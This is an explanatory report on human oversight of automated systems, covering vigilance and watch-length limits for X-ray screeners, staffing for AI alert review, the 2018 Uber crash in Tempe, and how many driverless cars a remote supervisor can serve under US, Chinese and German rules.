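People are less likely to find something if it rarely appears, even at the start of a watch. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. A screener who has passed 500 harmless bags in a row has learned that bags are nearly always harmless, and starts to pass them sooner and on less evidence.

In the terms used for face checks, this looks like a change in how readily people say "target", and not in sensitivity, their ability to tell targets from harmless items. Measuring that is harder than it sounds. When researchers made targets rarer, the usual measure of sensitivity, d′, went up, as if people saw better while looking for less time. Wolfe and colleagues argued that d′ was the wrong measure, because it assumes that the evidence varies as much among bags with a threat as among bags without one. The alternative is

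dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of threats that the screener finds, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags that the screener rejects. The new term, s, is the spread of the evidence among harmless bags divided by its spread among bags with a threat. If s is 1, dₐ equals d′. For X-ray images, researchers have repeatedly found s to be around 0.6.

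Suppose a screener finds 90 per cent of threats and wrongly rejects 15 per cent of harmless bags. Threats then become rarer, the screener grows more reluctant to reject a bag, and false alarms fall to 5 per cent. With s at 0.65 and the same sensitivity, the screener now finds about 81 per cent of threats. Misses have nearly doubled, from 10 to about 19 per cent, although the screener's eyesight and skill haven't changed.

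For someone who oversees AI, the targets are the system's mistakes, and a good system makes few. Suppose a guard checks alerts for six hours a day and spends two minutes on each, for a total of 180. If one alert in ten is wrong, the guard sees 18 mistakes a day. If one in a thousand is wrong, the guard sees one about every five and a half working days. London's police have already come close to this, with about one confirmed false alert in 170. At two alerts an hour, an officer would wait around 85 hours of deployment for the next false alert.

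Better software is still preferable, even if guards catch a smaller share of its mistakes. If 100 of 1,000 alerts are wrong and the guard catches 90 per cent of those mistakes, ten get through. If only one alert is wrong and the guard has an even chance of catching it, an average of half a mistake gets through. But an organisation that measured its overseers when the software was poor can't assume that they still catch 90 per cent of mistakes after the software improves.

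Airports try to counter the effect with fake threats. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to between 1 and 4 per cent of the X-ray images and immediately tells screeners whether they caught it. This makes targets more common and lets the airport measure each screener's hit rate. Buser found that measuring this rate with reasonable reliability takes about 100 fake threats per screener.

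A deployer could plant mistakes among an AI system's alerts in the same way, much as AESIA suggests with its "forced error" mode. But in one study that Buser cites, a third of the fake images looked unrealistic, so screeners may have learned to spot the fakes instead of the threats. If a football club planted false matches between people who look obviously different, its guards could score well and still miss false matches between people who look alike.

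### An hour without a break

Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested the limit directly in *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020), which Buser reprints in full. They had 71 professional screeners from a European airport examine simulated X-ray images for an hour, with at most twelve seconds per image. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, as the EU rule requires, while the other worked without breaks. Everyone did the test twice, a few weeks apart. In one session, half the bags contained a gun, knife or bomb, and in the other, one in eight did.

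Performance did not fall over the hour in either group, and the breaks made no difference. Sensitivity rose slightly after the first 20 minutes, perhaps because people needed time to warm up, and the screeners got faster over time. When threats were rarer, the screeners found a smaller share of them, as the low-prevalence effect predicts. This effect grew during the first 20 minutes, even though the researchers had told everyone how common the threats would be. Telling overseers that a system makes mistakes may therefore matter less than what they see for themselves.

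Screeners who worked without breaks felt more distressed than those who took them. On a scale from 1 to 5, average distress was 1.7 in the group without breaks and 1.4 in the group with them, according to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018), the newsletter of a Swiss organisation that does research for airports and sells them software. Sterchi (2023), in *Should security officers be limited to 20 minutes of X-ray image screening?*, describes the increase as small but statistically significant. Screeners in the group without breaks also differed more from one another, so a few may have found the hour hard even though average distress was low.

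Screening well for an hour in a quiet room doesn't show that people can do so several times a day for months. The screeners knew they were taking part in a test, and nobody would die if they missed a bomb. Threats were far more common than at a real airport, even in the harder session. The experiment was also too small to detect a fall of two percentage points in the hit rate.

Meuter and Lacherez had found a fall of about that size in 2016, using fake-threat records from a working airport. When screeners examined no more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate held steady for half an hour. At a faster pace, it fell from 94 per cent to 92 per cent after 20 minutes and 87 per cent after 30, according to *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023). CASRA's account puts the first two-point drop earlier, at ten minutes. Either way, the share of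 threats that busy screeners missed more than doubled within half an hour, from 6 to 13 per cent.

### Four months at a working airport

Buser and colleagues then studied the question at an international airport. For 18 weeks, 22 screeners in a remote room could examine images for up to 60 minutes at a time and stop earlier if they felt tired. Another 19 worked in sessions of roughly 20 minutes. The national aviation authority allowed this on condition that the researchers regularly monitored detection and stopped at once if security was at risk.

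| | Up to 60 minutes | About 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a session | 34.7 minutes | 20.8 minutes |
| Fake threats detected | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Bags sent for a manual search | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Average time per image | 3.6 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

None of the differences in the last three rows was statistically significant. Among screeners who could work longer, the hit rate fell during a session only when the workload was high, as it was for just 15 per cent of the images. These screeners also became faster and sent fewer bags for a search as a session went on.

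That pattern fits poorly with two of the theories. Boredom should have made people do worst when few bags came through, and depleted attention should have slowed them down. The results fit Rubinstein's idea that people save effort by hurrying, but the researchers couldn't separate false alarms from justified searches, so they couldn't rule out a loss of sensitivity.

The longer sessions caused no extra distress, and the screeners who worked them reported more engagement. This may be because they could choose when to stop, so a manager who imposed a fixed hour might get a different result.

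The study supports watches of 30 to 40 minutes better than watches of an hour. The average session lasted only 35 minutes, and the 15 screeners who answered a survey at the end said the work became difficult after 39 minutes on average. They considered 32 minutes the best length. Buser and colleagues recommend considering a limit of 30 or 40 minutes, first in remote rooms and, if trials there succeed, at noisier checkpoints. Most of this evidence comes from one research group, so a trial by another group would be valuable before the EU changes the rule.

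Differences between screeners explained about 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rate as time on task, workload, date and time of day combined. An airport might therefore gain more from testing its screeners and letting each stop when tired than from changing the limit on continuous watching by ten minutes.

### How many people it takes to staff one post

The length of a watch affects the wage bill. A control room where somebody must watch a system day and night needs cover for 168 hours a week. If each employee is available for 32 hours a week after leave, sickness and training, the post needs 168 ÷ 32, or 5.25 people.

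With w minutes of watching followed by r minutes off, the number becomes 5.25 × (w + r) ÷ w:

| Watching | Off | People per post |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | None | 5.25 |
| 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 6.1 |
| 40 minutes | 10 minutes | 6.6 |
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 7.0 |
| 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 7.9 |

The airport limit adds 2.6 people to the post, a 50% increase. A 40-minute limit would add only 1.3. If the watchers can do other useful work during their ten minutes away from watching, as screeners can at a checkpoint, the employer recovers most of that time.

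The figure of 7.9 assumes that posts can share relief staff, so that three people cover two posts and one of the three is off watch at any time. A site with a single post can't share relief staff this way, so it needs two people at all times, who take turns watching. That requires 10.5 employees, although each of the two is free for other work half the time. Small deployers would therefore find a 20-minute limit hardest to afford.

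### How many people it takes to check a day's alerts

Staffing a post depends on hours of coverage, while staffing a queue depends on how many cases arrive and how long each takes. Suppose a system produces 1,200 alerts a day and each takes two minutes to check, for a total of 40 hours of work. If each person has six productive hours in a shift, the organisation needs 6.7 people, which means seven on duty that day.

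If two people must check every alert, the work doubles to 80 hours and the number of people needed rises to 14. The EU's two-person rule doesn't require a second look at alerts that nobody will act on, so some arrangements take less work. The table assumes that the first checker confirms 22.5 per cent of alerts, as in the earlier stadium example.

| What the second person checks | Checks per day | Hours | People on duty |
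|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,200 | 40 | 7 |
| Only the alerts that the first person confirmed | 1,470 | 49 | 9 |
| The confirmed alerts and as many rejected ones | 1,740 | 58 | 10 |
| Everything | 2,400 | 80 | 14 |

A partly blind second check therefore costs only one more person than an ordinary one, and four fewer than checking everything twice.

These figures are for people on duty each day. If alerts arrive seven days a week and everyone works five, the organisation needs ten employees to check each alert once and 20 to check it twice, not counting holiday cover. The airport limit leaves only five hours and twenty minutes of checking in an eight-hour shift, so the number of people on duty each day would rise slightly, to eight for single checks and 15 for double checks.

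Averages also don't show the busy periods. If half of the 1,200 alerts arrive within four hours, as they might on the evening of a game, checking them takes five hours of work every hour. Five people would have to check without a pause, or ten if two must check each alert, while one person could handle the rest of the day. An employer that staffs for the average will have tired people hurrying through a backlog at the busiest time, and the airport screeners missed more under those conditions.

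### Which AI overseers the limit would suit

The closest match to baggage screening is an overseer who works through a steady stream of images. At 120 face matches an hour, the guard in the stadium control room has one every thirty seconds, which is arguably an uninterrupted flow. That is much slower than at an airport, so a watch of 30 or 40 minutes might do no harm. Guards who clear a face every ten seconds handle six a minute, just above the 5.4 a minute at which Meuter and Lacherez found a decline. A 20-minute watch seems a sensible starting point for these guards, though slowing the alerts might help more than adding breaks. The 5.4 figure is not a general threshold, since comparing two faces and checking a suitcase take different amounts of effort.

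The rule transfers less well to people who review cases, such as a recruiter who spends four hours reading 500 applications. A recruiter whose mind wanders can reread the paragraph, and having to stop after 20 minutes might interrupt a difficult file. Fatigue could still matter over a longer period. Ghylin and colleagues had screeners work through four one-hour blocks in a laboratory. In the later hours, the screeners found fewer threats, raised fewer false alarms and answered faster, but their ability to tell threats from harmless items did not measurably decline. If recruiters behave similarly, they would read applications faster in the fourth hour and correct fewer of the software's mistakes. A minimum time per application would address this more directly than a limit on continuous watching.

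Other overseers mostly wait. London's police get about two live alerts an hour, so there is no flow of images to interrupt, and even an identical rule would not apply to them. The alert gets their attention, so they don't have to stare at anything, but they do need to be nearby, awake and ready to decide.

The task is different when no alarm sounds and the overseer has to notice that something has gone wrong. People on the loop, including the safety driver in a self-driving car, are often in that position. Their task resembles Mackworth's clock test much more than baggage screening does, because the signal is rare and may last only a second. The EU limits how long screeners can watch continuously, though they seem to cope fairly well beyond 20 minutes, while the AI Act's general rule sets no limit for passive monitors, whose attention we have most reason to doubt.

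Better software can also change the kind of work an overseer does. The airport regulation lets "auto clear software" analyse an image in place of a screener. If the software correctly clears half the harmless bags, the screener gets half as many images, and threats are about twice as common among them. That should ease both the workload and the difficulty of spotting rare targets. But the screener never sees the bags that the software wrongly clears, so somebody has to check a sample of the cleared bags separately.

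The history of the 20-minute limit is a reason not to copy it into AI law unchanged. The figure apparently came from a different task, and two recent amendments left it in place although the newer evidence points to 30 or 40 minutes. Its advantage is that an inspector can check it with a stopwatch. The airport trial suggests that a law or standard could keep this advantage by setting a default limit, while allowing longer watches for any deployer that shows that its overseers catch as many planted mistakes at the end of a watch as at the beginning.

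That test is only practical for detecting a large drop. By the usual statistical standards, a deployer would need about 200 planted mistakes at the start of its watches and 200 at the end to detect a fall from 90 to 80 per cent. Suppose it handles 1,200 alerts a day and plants a mistake in one of every 46, the rate at which the airport trial's longer-working group saw fake threats. Its team would see about 26 a day, nine of them in the last third of a watch, so the test would take a little over three weeks. Detecting a fall from 94 to 92 per cent would require about 2,500 planted mistakes at each end, which would take most of a year.

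## Driverless cars and the number of vehicles per supervisor

The safety driver in a self-driving test car watches one vehicle from inside it. Driverless taxi companies have since moved their staff from the cars to offices, where one person may serve dozens of vehicles. This changes the main question from whether one person is enough for a car to how many cars one person can serve.

### The death in Tempe

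On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Its software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software predicted an imminent collision. It then delayed braking for a second in case the alarm was false, and relied on the operator to prevent the crash.

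The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

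Before September 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other sat beside them and used a laptop to follow the car's planned path and note unusual events. In September and October, Uber had one person do both jobs, after installing a tablet that made the notes easier to enter. It told investigators that the change let it run more test cars.

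The NTSB criticised that decision, finding that it gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a colleague who might have spotted a hazard or reminded her of her duties. But it gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against "automation complacency", which is closely related to automation bias. The statement of probable cause does not mention the removal of the second operator, and the NTSB did not conclude that a second operator would have saved the woman's life.

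That caution seems right, because the second person's main task was on a laptop, so they too might have been looking down. In the flight simulations by Skitka's group, two-person crews missed as many failures as people working alone. A colleague may help more by discouraging misconduct than by spotting hazards, since few people would watch television for forty minutes beside a workmate who is supposed to report them for it.

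A shorter watch probably wouldn't have helped. Nineteen minutes is just inside the 20-minute limit for airport screeners, the NTSB ruled out fatigue, and the show was already playing before the car reached a public road. Uber's rule requiring a break only after four and a half hours of driving wasn't what went wrong in Tempe, though that interval looks far too long for this kind of work.

Better supervision of the operators might have prevented the crash. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings, even though they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and monitored the operators' attention in real time. It also changed the software and cut the top speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour, so any later improvement in safety would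 be weak evidence that the second person helped.

### Watching, answering and driving from a distance

Uber's Tempe centre employed 254 operators for 40 cars. A taxi company staffed that way would save nothing on drivers, so the business depends on having few people serve many cars. The number of cars each person can serve depends on the work that person does.

Some supervisors watch one or more cars continuously on a screen and have to notice when something goes wrong. Each additional car takes attention from the other cars. Other supervisors wait until a car's software reports a problem, such as an unusual road closure, and then suggest a route or approve the software's plan. A remote driver steers and brakes the car over a data link and can drive only one car at a time. Delay on the link also matters much more to a remote driver than to the other supervisors. *Remote Back Seat Operators*,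 a report on the industry by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 40 kilometres an hour, a car travels more than three metres in that time.

California's rules separate the last two roles. In the January 2026 draft from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), *Express Terms* (2026), a "remote assistant" gives a vehicle information or advice so that it can continue its trip, while a "remote driver" performs at least part of the driving in real time. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department changed both definitions to match an industry standard after companies objected to its earlier wording.

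Most companies say their staff only answer requests from the cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that its agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle, and that its software can reject their advice. But Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort, for example to move it out of a dangerous position. Waymo also has a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, though by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

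One person can supervise far more cars by answering requests than by watching them, but this depends on the software detecting when it needs help. The MASAI trial had a similar weakness, because a wrong risk score could remove a second radiologist just when one was needed. In Tempe, the software sounded its alert about 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for a remote assistant waiting for a request to do anything. Baum and Laux's account of oversight requires someone to be prepared to monitor the system, so a person who only answers requests is arguably not an overseer. The driving software has to prevent collisions by itself, and the remote assistant mostly gets stuck cars moving again.

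### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, worked out a way to estimate how many robots one person can handle. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, they measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work before it needs attention. Interaction time is how long a person then spends on it.

Suppose a driverless taxi runs for 30 minutes, needs two minutes of help, and then runs for another 30. It occupies its supervisor for two minutes in every 32, or one sixteenth of the time. Sixteen such cars would therefore fill the supervisor's whole day. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use that name for the number of robots one person can operate at the same time. In terms of neglect time and interaction time,

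fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

With these figures, one supervisor can oversee 30 ÷ 2 + 1 = 16 cars. While one car drives by itself for 30 minutes, the supervisor has time to help 15 others, and the "+ 1" counts the first car.

The formula gives an upper limit because it leaves the supervisor no time for anything except helping. If the supervisor needs a minute to work out where each car is and what is around it, every request takes three minutes and the fan-out falls to 30 ÷ 3 + 1, or 11.

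It also assumes that requests are evenly spaced, with the first car needing help at noon, the second at 12:02, and so on to the sixteenth at 12:30. Real requests come at random. Sometimes three cars get stuck within a minute, and sometimes none do for ten. The supervisor can't use the quiet minutes to handle requests that haven't come yet, so cars have to wait when several need help at once.

### How long the cars wait

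A simple queueing model shows how quickly the waits grow. It keeps the averages of 30 minutes between requests and two minutes of help but lets both vary at random (mathematically, both times follow an exponential distribution). A car that is waiting can't send a new request, so its full cycle lasts 32 minutes plus the wait. The supervisor spends two minutes on each car per cycle, so for N cars,

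share of time busy = 2N ÷ (32 + average wait)

| Cars per supervisor | Supervisor busy | Average wait for help | Cars stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 0.4 minutes | 0.3 |
| 8 | 48% | 1.3 minutes | 0.8 |
| 12 | 69% | 2.8 minutes | 1.6 |
| 16 | 86% | 5.4 minutes | 3.2 |
| 20 | 95% | 9.9 minutes | 5.7 |

The last column assumes that a car stands still until the supervisor has finished helping it. With 16 cars, the number the formula allows, about three are stopped in the road at any moment, and each waits more than five minutes for help that takes two. The supervisor is still idle 14 per cent of the time. A manager who saw only that idle time might add four cars, which would nearly double the wait.

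Cars wait much less when supervisors share the work. If ten supervisors serve 120 cars together, and each request goes to whoever is free, the ratio is still 12 cars per person, but the average wait falls from 2.8 minutes to about 11 seconds because when one supervisor is busy, another is usually free. A small company therefore needs more supervisors per car than a large one to give the same service, and a law that set one ratio for both would be too loose for the small company or too strict for the large one.

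It seems wise to leave supervisors some spare capacity, even when they work in a group. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied operators who supervised robots together, in an experiment and a computer simulation. Their results suggest that operators may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity. The robots weren't taxis, so the study supports leaving a margin but doesn't show how large it should be for taxis.

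### What the companies disclose

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies to ask how their remote staff work. All seven replied, but according to his office, none disclosed how often its vehicles need help. Without that figure, nobody outside the companies can calculate how many vehicles one person can supervise.

Waymo declined to give its operator-to-vehicle ratios because it considers them confidential. But it disclosed that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. That figure includes cars that were charging or parked, so the number of cars on the road per agent must have been lower.

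Waymo's other figures imply an upper limit on how much remote help its cars get. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars provide more than 400,000 rides in that time. If the agents never paused, they could spend an average of at most 106 seconds on each ride. The true average is presumably much lower, because agents are sometimes idle and also do other jobs, such as checking whether a car is clean. The cars therefore don't rely on constant remote help, but the figures don't show whether a typical ride needs ten seconds of advice or none.

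The 70 agents also don't form one pool. Waymo wrote that agents may take only the kinds of request they are certified to handle. Markey's office published its letter and those of other companies with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), which covers only the self-driving truck company Aurora. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and only a specialised team in the United States handles the most complex events, such as collisions. After a crash, the relevant number is the size of that team, which Waymo didn't give.

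DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported in October that the fleet had since grown to about 4,000 vehicles and that the company planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. At 43 vehicles per agent, 20,000 vehicles would require about 465 agents on duty. If Waymo kept only 70, each would serve about 286 vehicles. Waymo wrote in its letter that requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved and that staffing will change accordingly, so the number of agents will probably be between 70 and 465.

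Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also adjusts the number of cars. It says in its letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, will take robotaxis out of service, bring in more staff or pass work to another centre. Withdrawing cars is a sensible way to manage the ratio, because a company can usually do it faster than it can train people. Motional, another developer, says its training takes about 60 days.

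The companies disclosed more about working hours than about ratios. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, with lunch and other breaks. Tesla's staff typically spend seven and a half hours in their seats, with two 15-minute breaks and half an hour for lunch. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, requires ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. This is the closest of the three to a limit on watch length, though the evidence on continuous watching applies only loosely to these workers because they answer requests.

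### What the law requires

In the United States, no federal standard governs remote assistance, according to Markey's office. California has the most detailed state rules. The DMV adopted the latest revision on 28 April 2026, and some parts take effect later than others. In a paper for a June hearing, the California State Assembly (2026) called this revision the most significant since 2018. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes licence, permit and training standards for remote drivers and assistants but mentions no maximum number of vehicles per person.

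Two other provisions affect staffing indirectly. Companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and ambulance crews within 30 seconds, so they need enough supervisors to do this reliably. The DMV can also limit the size of a company's fleet when public safety requires it. If a company's cars kept blocking streets because nobody answered their requests for help, the department could reduce the number of cars without setting a ratio of cars to supervisors.

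In December 2023, China's transport ministry issued trial guidelines that let fully driverless taxis operate in designated areas with remote safety staff, if the city government agrees. The guidelines require at least one remote staff member for every three taxis. In the queueing example, a supervisor with three cars would be busy less than a fifth of the time, and the average wait would be about 16 seconds. At that ratio, a company with 4,000 taxis would need 1,334 people on duty, compared with 93 at the ratio Waymo's figures imply.

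The Chinese limit looks wasteful if the staff only answer requests. It makes more sense if they are supposed to watch the cars, since one person can plausibly follow three video feeds but not 43. It also suits a new technology whose request rate the regulator doesn't yet trust. But a company whose cars come to need less help can't assign more of them to each person unless the ministry revises the limit.

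Germany's Road Traffic Act has required "technical supervision" of cars that drive autonomously since 2021, but it sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor. The supervisor is a natural person who can switch off the autonomous driving function and approve manoeuvres that the car proposes. The supervisor must assess a proposed manoeuvre when the car signals one, switch off the function when the car signals that this is necessary, and contact the passengers if the car has stopped for safety. Most of these duties begin with a signal from the car, so the supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously. However, a supervisor with so many vehicles that signals went unanswered would fail to perform these duties.

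The EU AI Act has little direct effect on any of this. The version adopted in 2024 exempts AI covered by the EU vehicle approval laws listed in Section B of Annex I from most of the Act's requirements, including Articles 14 and 26. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new technical rules for vehicles. Because those requirements include Article 14 but not the deployer's duties in Article 26, a future vehicle rule might require manufacturers to make remote supervision effective. The number of people in the control room therefore depends mainly on vehicle law and on national traffic laws such as Germany's.

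The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles define a "remote intervention operator", who can help from outside the vehicle where the manufacturer's safety concept includes one. The definition doesn't specify a number of vehicles per operator either.

### When many cars need help at once

All the calculations so far assume that cars get stuck independently. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote agent. The company said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that the surge in requests had created a backlog. Some cars waited at junctions for a response and added to the congestion.

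The fan-out formula helps explain why. In the earlier example, ten supervisors oversee 120 cars and could in theory serve 160 on a normal day. During a power cut, each car might reach a dark junction every three minutes and need 30 seconds of help. The fan-out falls to 3 ÷ 0.5 + 1, or seven cars per person, so the ten can serve at most 70. The other 50 cars' worth of requests pile up for as long as the lights are out, even though each request takes a quarter of the usual time.

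Sharing the work among a large group of supervisors doesn't help much here, because they all get busy at the same time. Adding supervisors helps, but a company would have to employ them for the sake of a few days a year. Preventing the requests is cheaper. Waymo said it would give its software more information about power cuts so that its cars could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. That wouldn't prevent a rush of requests from another cause, such as a flood or a faulty map.

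Extra remote staff can't help when cars lose their connection to them. In August 2023, about ten cars operated by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, stopped in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked traffic. Cruise said a music festival had overloaded the mobile network that the cars needed to reach their remote staff. Several companies told Markey that their vehicles are designed to stop safely if they lose the connection. This protects the passengers, but the stopped cars can still delay an ambulance.

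### What a ratio measures

As the cars improve, the average ratio becomes a poorer guide to staffing. Suppose a car needs two minutes of help only once in ten hours. The formula then gives 600 ÷ 2 + 1, or 301 cars per person. A company that gave each supervisor 100 cars would have quiet control rooms nearly every day, and would find out whether it had enough staff only during a power cut, when many cars could need help at once.

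Better software may also leave people with harder requests. According to Motional's letter, about 90 per cent of the company's remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By early 2026 the share was about 6 per cent, because its cars had learned to get around most of them. If the remaining requests take longer, the fan-out can fall even though the cars need help less often. For example, if the time between requests rises from 30 minutes to 60, but the time spent on each rises from two minutes to five, one person can serve 13 cars instead of 16.

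The same ratio can also correspond to very different service. A company might move from 20 to 40 cars per person because its cars send half as many requests, or because it lets the cars wait longer or hurries its staff. To tell these apart, a regulator would need to know how many requests the cars send, how long they wait and how often the answers are wrong. Markey's report mentions an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. The companies' main assurance is that their software rejects unsafe advice, but in this case it didn't. We can't tell from one incident how common such errors are, and the report doesn't link this one to workload, but it is a good reason to count wrong answers as well as slow ones.

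California's new rules will provide one useful figure by requiring companies to report when a driverless vehicle becomes immobilised. A regulator could also limit waiting times, for example by requiring companies to answer 95 per cent of requests within 30 seconds, measured separately for the busiest hour of the year. A large company could meet that standard with fewer people per car than a small one, and either could meet it by improving its software or taking cars off the road. The standard would also need a check on accuracy, because the easiest way to meet it would be to approve whatever the car proposes.
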